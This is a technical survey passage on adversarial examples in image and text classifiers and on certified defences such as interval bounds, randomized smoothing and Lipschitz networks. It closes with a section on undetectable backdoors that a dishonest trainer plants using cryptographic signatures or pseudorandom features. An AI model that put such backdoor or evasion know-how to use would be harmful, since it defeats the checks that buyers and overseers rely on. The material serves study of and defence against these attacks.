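Many practical attacks can change a picture visibly, as long as it stays recognisable. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on visible changes such as coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture. Six people labelled more than 93% of a set of patterned pictures correctly at every strength tested, while the accuracy of most of the models compared with them often dropped sharply even at the weakest strength. Zimmerli and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks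 further on pictures, half of which had such patterns. This protected the networks against new arrangements of shapes but not against new colours.

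## Why classifiers can be misled

Even the most robust CIFAR-10 network mislabels about a quarter of test images under attack. Researchers still disagree about why changes too faint for people to notice affect classifiers. The main explanations are that neural networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, that they rely on predictive patterns people cannot see, that the data makes accuracy and robustness conflict, and that networks accept a huge range of images as members of a class. These explanations overlap, and more than one may be right.

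### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to an input add up in neural networks much as they do in linear classifiers, because the networks consist of nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The common view at the time was instead that deep networks are so irregular that tiny pockets of wrong answers are scattered among the right ones.

If networks are nearly linear, the direction of a change to an input matters more than its exact length, and networks that learn similar weights should make similar mistakes. If wrong answers instead lay in tiny pockets, a slightly longer or shorter change would often fail, and two networks would seldom make the same mistake. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a digit further and further in the FGSM direction and found that the wrong label persisted over a wide range. They also tested other classifiers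 on digits built to mislead a deep network. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear classifier that responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Random choice among nine wrong digits would give 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

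The RBF network also mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence was only 1.2%, while the deep network was highly confident in its mistakes. However, RBF networks recognise new images poorly, and deeper versions proved hard to train. Averaging the outputs of twelve ordinary networks hardly helped, as an attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate. This is evidence against the idea that the errors come from random quirks of each network.

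Many modern networks divide their input space into regions, and the scores change linearly within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because a network can still respond almost linearly along a path that crosses many boundaries if its slope changes little at each. Catastrophic overfitting is a more serious problem for the linear explanation, because it leaves networks vulnerable to misleading images that a linear approximation fails to find.

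Linear classifiers also differ in how easily an attacker can mislead them. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studied training data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent tends towards the classifier that tolerates the largest L2 changes to the training examples. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, tends towards the one that tolerates the largest L-infinity changes. So although linearity explains how small changes add up, the damage depends on which inputs have weight in the classifier.

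### Useful patterns that people cannot see

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, networks rely on faint patterns because those patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ that averages zero, the feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

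$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

Some features help a classifier predict the correct label but are fragile, meaning that a small change to the input can make them misleading. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, even a fragile one. If this explains why classifiers can be misled, inputs altered to fool one network should also tend to fool others, because separate networks trained on similar images should learn the same fragile features.

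Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are useful on their own by building training sets in which every label looks wrong to a person. For each training image, they chose another label, made a small change that led an ordinary network to give the image that label, and stored the altered image under it. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "frog" after an invisible change that the network associates with frogs. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

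They made two versions of this training set. In one, they chose the new labels at random, so the visible content of an image gave almost no information about its label. The new network still reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In the other, they gave every image in a class the same new label, for example labeling all dogs as frogs. A network that learned from visible content would then call real dogs frogs and fail the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on ImageNet.

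Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they altered another, randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last internal layer. They gave the altered image the training image's label. They then trained a new network on the altered images without any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The table shows accuracy on the original test images, with L2 limits for the attacks.

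| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched by the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made classifiers considerably more robust, though much less robust than adversarial training did. Their fragility must therefore come partly from the data and not only from the way networks learn.

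Several researchers replied in the same year. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them cannot learn the original task. They seem to exploit defects in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit fragile features from Nakkiran's kind, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

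Another reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the small changes might carry some robust information about the new label. It estimated that this leakage could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the version with fixed label swaps controls for this, because the robust features there point to the wrong answer.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images, all with wrong labels, and it still learned to classify the original test images. He sees the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. If he is right, a good score in that experiment shows that the first network's mistakes contain information about the task, but it is weaker evidence that the small changes themselves consist of natural image features.

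The relabelling result has held up on medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five collections, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. But Mouton and colleagues chose the new labels at random, so leakage may have raised these scores.

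TRADES is a training method that discourages reliance on fragile features. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered accuracy on undamaged tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% when the test images were degraded by blur, noise and similar damage. On retinal scans, it lowered accuracy on undamaged images by about 10 percentage points but raised accuracy on damaged ones from 27.7% to 60.9%. It produced no such gain on pneumonia X-rays. A hospital that changes its scanner could therefore have a reason to prefer robust features even if it expects no attackers.

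### A conflict built into the data

If fragile features improve accuracy, a classifier that stops using them may have to become less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which this is unavoidable. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The input also has many weak features that vary randomly around a tiny multiple of the label.

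Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, independent given the label, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a variance of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But if the label is +1, the sum of all the weak features has a mean of $10{,}000 \times 0.03 = 300$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The sum has the wrong sign only if it falls three standard deviations below its mean, so a classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, which is much better than using the strong feature alone.

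An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The mean of the sum then moves from 300 to −300, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, hardly changes.

A cleverer classifier cannot escape the problem. Consider an input with the label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. After the attack, it looks exactly like an unattacked input with the label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of them. It therefore gives the right answer for at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look like them, and those come from 95% of the data. Its robust accuracy cannot exceed $0.2 \times 95\% = 19\%$. In general, for a clean error rate of $r$,

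$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{0.95}{0.05}\, r = 19r.$$

More training data does not help, because the limit comes from the task itself. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the weak features are made slightly stronger, adversarial training leads a common linear classifier to use only the strong feature, while ordinary training gives it over 99% accuracy without the attack and under 1% with it.

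Linear classifiers trained on MNIST showed a similar pattern. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with little relation to the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength. A classifier given ordinary training on only the most informative pixels was robust, and adding less informative pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

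*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above make this objection plausible. When the strong feature is +1 and the weak features add up to −300, the odds are more than three million to one that the label is −1, so anyone who knew how the data arose would change their answer too. Tsipras and colleagues count the original label as correct because, with images, people decide the right label and do not notice the weak features.

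A second objection is that real images may not resemble the artificial task, in which the two classes overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between differently labelled images in four datasets and found them much larger than the usual epsilon. If no perturbation set contains images from two classes, some function can label every image in each set correctly. The trade-off is then "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods. Closer pairs may exist outside these datasets, but they would be too rare to affect accuracy much.

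Even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one, and shows that this does not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned from data. The loss of clean accuracy measured in adversarial training may therefore reflect a shortage of data more than an unavoidable trade-off. This would fit the results on CIFAR-10, where training on extra photographs greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy.

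### Class regions that are far too large

When Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network images of random noise, it assigned a probability above 50% to a single digit in 98% of cases. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest an explanation based on this kind of behaviour: the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is so large that every other image lies close to it.

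To measure such a class region, they started from random noise and changed it step by step until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

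For CIFAR-10 images, the ratio cannot exceed 3,072. It was about 3,060 for an ordinarily trained network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The problem also occurs with larger images and in models without a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, had a ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a string of meaningless letters produced a region about as large as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

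A simple geometric model shows why the number of directions matters. In the model, a class region is an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of $D$ directions. The remaining $D-d$ directions add $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance between the region and a random image. In simulations with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for regions that extended in few directions to about 50 for regions that extended in all of them. The model illustrates the trend but does not by itself produce adversarial examples, because an L-infinity change of 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3, far less than 50.

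Salvatore and colleagues then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In more robust networks, the class regions had fewer dimensions and were further from random images. The squared distance from a random image to a region was about 600 for the smallest regions and close to zero for the largest. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250. Most images sampled from the regions looked like noise, but a few from the smallest regions of highly robust networks showed a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

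These are correlations, so adversarial training might shrink the regions as a side effect of making networks robust. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the differences. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to the right label when they classify an image correctly, so a region above 90% leaves out many ordinary photographs. The comparison with people is indirect because Salvatore and colleagues measured a collection of photographs, not the full set of images that people would accept as a cat, for example. A direct test would be to train networks to have smaller regions and see whether they become more robust.

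### Does robust training give human-like judgment?

If fragile features and oversized regions make networks judge images differently from people, adversarial training might bring their judgments closer together. Some evidence supports this. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlight parts of an image that make sense to people, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested the reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training networks so that the gradient for each class pointed, for example, towards a typical image of that class. These networks became much more robust than ordinary ones without being trained on attacked images.

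Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four adversarially trained ImageNet networks with people. For each pair of networks, they adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one network confidently gave the picture one label, such as "lion", and the other confidently gave it another, such as "race car". This search produced 1,008 images from six pairs of networks and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

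Each network matched an individual person's choice only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images aimed at that network. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

The design of the experiment partly explains these figures. The two networks always disagree, so a person's choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. As Reznik and colleagues point out, a single network could still have scored much higher. In their simulations, a network whose judgments matched people's reached about 86% to 88%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the others, but 50% is a poor measure of how far they all are from human judgment.

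The images aimed at other networks give a better estimate of how often a network agrees with people. On these, the four networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the images averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is substantial, but it is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images were chosen for being ones that robust networks disagree about.

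Reznik and colleagues did not include ordinarily trained networks, so their study cannot show whether adversarial training made the networks more human-like. They cite earlier work by Golan and colleagues on smaller images, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Among the seventeen networks in their own study, however, those with higher clean accuracy or higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Reznik and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which specifies the right answer only within a small distance of real photographs and leaves the boundaries between classes elsewhere largely to chance.

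## Defences that come with a proof

Even a thorough attack can miss an adversarial example. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a handwritten 8 with 200 steps of PGD and ten restarts, using an epsilon of 0.1. The network still labelled the worst picture they found as an 8, but an exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found a picture that the network labelled as a 2. A certificate rules out missed examples like this one, because it is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the classifier's answer.

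### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate applies to one input and one perturbation set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier mistakes a picture of a dog for a frog, a certificate may guarantee that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture. A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the perturbation set, such as rotating the picture.

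Being robust is also different from being easy to certify. A simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. An adversarially trained network may withstand every attack in the perturbation set even if no one can prove it.

Most practical certifiers are sound but incomplete. They never certify an input that has an adversarial example, but they may fail to certify one that has none.

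### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain every value the network could produce. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, it is easiest to describe each range by its centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. For a ReLU unit, the method simply replaces a negative end of the range with zero.

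Consider a picture with two pixels, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and an epsilon of 0.1. The layer has two units:

| Unit | Centre | Half-width | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |

Call the two outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$, and suppose that the right label leads the only other label by $h_2 - 2h_1 - 0.2$. On the original picture the lead is 0.5. The lowest lead that the ranges allow is

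$$0.7 - 2 \times 0.3 - 0.2 = -0.1.$$

This bound is negative, so the method cannot certify the picture, even though no adversarial example exists. The true minimum is +0.1, at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$. The bound is too low because it combines $h_2 = 0.7$, which requires the first pixel to be 0.4, with $h_1 = 0.3$, which requires the same pixel to be 0.6. With an epsilon of 0.05, the lowest lead is +0.2 and the certificate succeeds.

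In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and after ordinary training the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks on the bounds. They calculated the cross-entropy loss from the lowest score the bounds allow for the right label and the highest they allow for every other label. This loss is never below the true maximum, whereas the loss that PGD finds can be, so a low enough value proves that no allowed change to the input causes a wrong prediction. They gradually raised epsilon from zero during training and gave the ordinary loss half of the weight by the end. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

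The networks adapted so that the simple bounds became nearly exact. For CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255, the intervals alone could not rule out errors on 68.4% of test pictures. An exact solver, given up to ten minutes per picture, lowered this only to 68.0%. With an epsilon of 2/255, the solver made more difference, lowering the figure from 55.9% to 50.0%.

Loose bounds reduce accuracy because training favours networks for which the bounds are tight, and these classify less well. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds that has 48.9% clean accuracy, 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, with an epsilon of 8/255. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the last two figures, so a better proof could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The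 best adversarially trained network, which has no certificate, reaches 73.7% under AutoAttack with the same epsilon. SABR, a later training method, gives the same certified accuracy as interval bounds, 35.3%, but raises clean accuracy to 52.0%. With an epsilon of 2/255, SABR reaches much higher accuracy, 79.5% clean and 62.6% certified.

Larger images and networks are even harder to certify. Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with an epsilon of 1/255, and clean accuracy was only 16%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, in line with other recent work on certified training.

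### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used randomized smoothing to build a new classifier from any base classifier. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, lets the base classifier label each copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to the new classifier, not the base classifier, and does not require following values through the network.

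Suppose there are two labels, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the base classifier gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. The vote then cannot change for any alteration with an L2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p = 0.9$ the inverse is 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is 0.64.

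The proof considers what happens to the cloud of noisy copies when an attacker shifts the picture by $\delta$. The whole cloud moves by $\delta$ and still overlaps with the old one, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier is a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to the shift. Its share of votes for the winning label falls to

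$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.5 can reduce the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. With two labels, nobody can prove a larger L2 radius without knowing more about the base classifier. With more than two labels, the formula still gives a valid radius if all other votes count as votes for a single rival label.

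Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 new ones to find a value that $p$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the winning label, the certified radius in the example falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63. With 90 out of only 100 copies, it falls to about 0.38. Even if every copy receives the winning label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 copies and $2.5\sigma$ with 1,000.

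Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certification is also slow. It took 15 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 pictures. Labelling an ImageNet picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests a faster method on small devices, including a Raspberry Pi.

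Low noise leaves pictures easy to recognise but cannot certify large radii, while high noise certifies larger radii but for fewer pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses a noise level for each picture. An attacker might alter a picture to change the chosen level, so the method also applies smoothing to the choice. The certified radius is the smaller of two radii, one within which the noise level stays the same and one within which the label does. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5 to 1 was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that varied the noise. Labelling a picture took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

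The base classifier also has to recognise noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such pictures, while later systems use a diffusion model to remove the noise before an existing classifier labels the picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures differ from the originals, especially with high noise. They added adversarial training to this certified defence, using a method similar to PGD to find noise that makes the classifier fail after cleaning, then training the classifier on the results. If the search misses the worst noise, certified accuracy may be lower, but the certificates remain valid because the theorem holds for any base classifier.

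### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A third approach produces a certificate from a single pass through the network. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its list of scores by more than $L \times d$. If the winning label leads the runner-up by $m$, the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

For example, the shortest way to close a lead of 0.5 is to lower one score by 0.25 and raise the other by 0.25, a distance of 0.35. With $L = 1$, the picture must therefore change by at least 0.35.

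Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid $L$ for the whole network, but it is usually too large to be useful. Ten layers, each with a constant of 2, give $L = 1{,}024$. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of at most 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which leave distances unchanged, and train the network to produce large leads. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to keep matrices orthogonal during training that takes less computation, which let them train networks with up to two billion parameters. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of two earlier Lipschitz networks at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

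| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.28 | Certified, radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger, with synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

More data and larger networks thus help both certified defences and adversarial training. But certified accuracy is still well below accuracy under attack. A ResNet-18 with ordinary L2 adversarial training was 77.1% accurate against attacks with a limit of 0.5, which is larger than any limit in the table.

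On ImageNet, the certificates of Cohen and colleagues from 2019 still cover more pictures at radius 1 than those of LipNeXt, which have no sampling error:

| Method | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3 | 44% | 12% |
| LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
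| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 for a newer method that uses smoothing noise. It also reports certificates at radius 2 with $\sigma = 0.25$. This radius is eight times the noise level, far more than the standard theorem can certify from any practical number of samples, so these results must use a different argument and are hard to compare with the others.

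These radii are small by the standards of L-infinity attacks, which are usually allowed to change each colour value by up to 4/255. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of L2 size 1 spread evenly over them moves each by only 0.66/255.

Software errors can also make a certificate invalid. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found flaws in the public code of one Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at an L2 radius of 1.58, although the model had adversarial examples within that radius. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large.

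### Lists of substitute words

Certificates for text need a different perturbation set, because a word cannot change by 0.03 as a pixel value can. Usually, each word has a fixed list of allowed substitutes. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five options, including the original, the set contains $5^{20}$ sentences, or about 95 trillion. That is too many to check individually, but interval bounds can be computed from the 100 word options alone.

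*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) starts with the vectors of numbers that represent words inside a network. For each position in the sentence, it finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the allowed words' vectors. As with images, it then carries these ranges through the network and trains on the resulting upper bound on the loss.

The ranges form a box that also contains vectors belonging to no allowed word. Suppose a word and its only substitute have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a unit that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gets a range of −1 to 1, although its value is 0 for both words. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) notes that this unnecessary space can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. The paper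 uses a tighter set for adversarial training but does not provide a certificate.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) first represents the substitutions as a simplex, a shape whose corners are the allowed options, then switches to intervals. A linear layer reaches its extreme values at the corners, so checking only those gives the correct range of 0 to 0 in the example. The method works for character changes as well as synonyms. But the intervals still widen in later layers, and according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they become too loose to certify anything for BERT, a deep language model.

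SAFER (Ye et al., 2020) applies smoothing to text. It replaces words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, then takes a majority vote over the predictions for the altered sentences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes an approach of this kind that works with any model, including models that split words into smaller pieces.

A simplified calculation shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the defence replaces each word with one drawn at random from a list of 100, and the lists for a word and the attacker's substitute share 95 entries. Swapping one word changes at most 5% of the votes, and swapping five changes at most $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. If the winning label has 80% of the votes, it keeps at least 57%, which is still a majority.

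The lists must overlap heavily for this to work, so they have to include words that are not close in meaning. The 2022 study of causal intervention found that this forced SAFER to connect many unrelated words, and that clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as robustness increased. The study's own method reached 76.5% certified accuracy on IMDB film reviews and 90.6% on Yelp reviews.

All of these guarantees depend on the lists, so they do not cover an attacker who rephrases the sentence or a prover that writes a new solution. Brau and colleagues describe a more flexible certificate from 2025, which covers any insertions, deletions or replacements up to a certain number. But it relies on a Lipschitz constant, which the standard attention layers in today's language models do not have.

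### How hard the exact problem is

Certifiers settle for incomplete answers because exact ones can be extremely hard to compute. The result of Marro and Lombardi that the defender's problem is harder than the attacker's rests on two theorems about ReLU networks, for inputs that a computer stores with a fixed number of bits. The first concerns the attacker's problem for a classifier $f$ and an input $x$:

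$$\exists\, x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon: \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

This problem, deciding whether an adversarial example exists, is NP-complete for the L-infinity norm and every other $p > 0$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a correct "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is the adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the classifier on it. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. The theorem's proof uses networks that compute logical formulas, so that finding an adversarial example means finding values that make a formula true. Proving that no adversarial example exists is therefore coNP-complete.

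The second theorem concerns the defender's choice of parameters $\theta$ from a permitted set:

$$\exists\, \theta\;\; \forall\, x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon: \quad f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x).$$

This problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even for a single input. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step. Most complexity theorists believe this class is strictly larger than NP. Even a proposed $\theta$ is hard to check, because doing so requires ruling out every possible $x'$.

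Because both theorems concern the worst case, they do not rule out efficient certificates for networks designed or trained to be easy to certify.

The defender can also gain the advantage by running the defence when the classifier receives an input. Marro and Lombardi describe a system that runs an exact attack on each input and rejects the input if a perturbation within epsilon can change its label. Running this defence is NP-hard in the worst case, but no attack within epsilon can succeed, and finding a larger attack that succeeds is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. Exact attacks are too slow for large networks. Ordinary attacks give no guarantee, but on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the best result from seven of them overestimated the true distance to the decision boundary by only 2% to 5% on average.

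### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

So far, the person training the classifier has wanted it to be robust. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is about a dishonest trainer. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by slightly altering the application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The classifier still behaves normally on all the bank's tests.

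Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input and changes its answer if it finds one. Someone who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, and seeing some backdoored inputs does not help them make new ones. But someone who reads the classifier's code may notice the signature check.

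The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that chooses part of the model at random. The dishonest trainer replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random, and otherwise follows the method exactly. Detecting the difference would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar but preliminary construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but do not show that the same is possible for the deep networks in common use.

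Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and somebody can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. An efficient certifier that was always right would be such a test, so no such certifier can exist for these classifiers.

An incomplete certifier avoids the contradiction because it can decline to certify a classifier. A sound one must decline to certify the backdoored classifier, and because it cannot distinguish that classifier from the robust one, it must almost always decline to certify the robust one too. If a sound certifier does certify a network's output on some input, no backdoor can change that output within the certified radius, whoever trained the network. A buyer who distrusts the trainer could therefore insist on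 a network designed for certification, though such networks are still less accurate.

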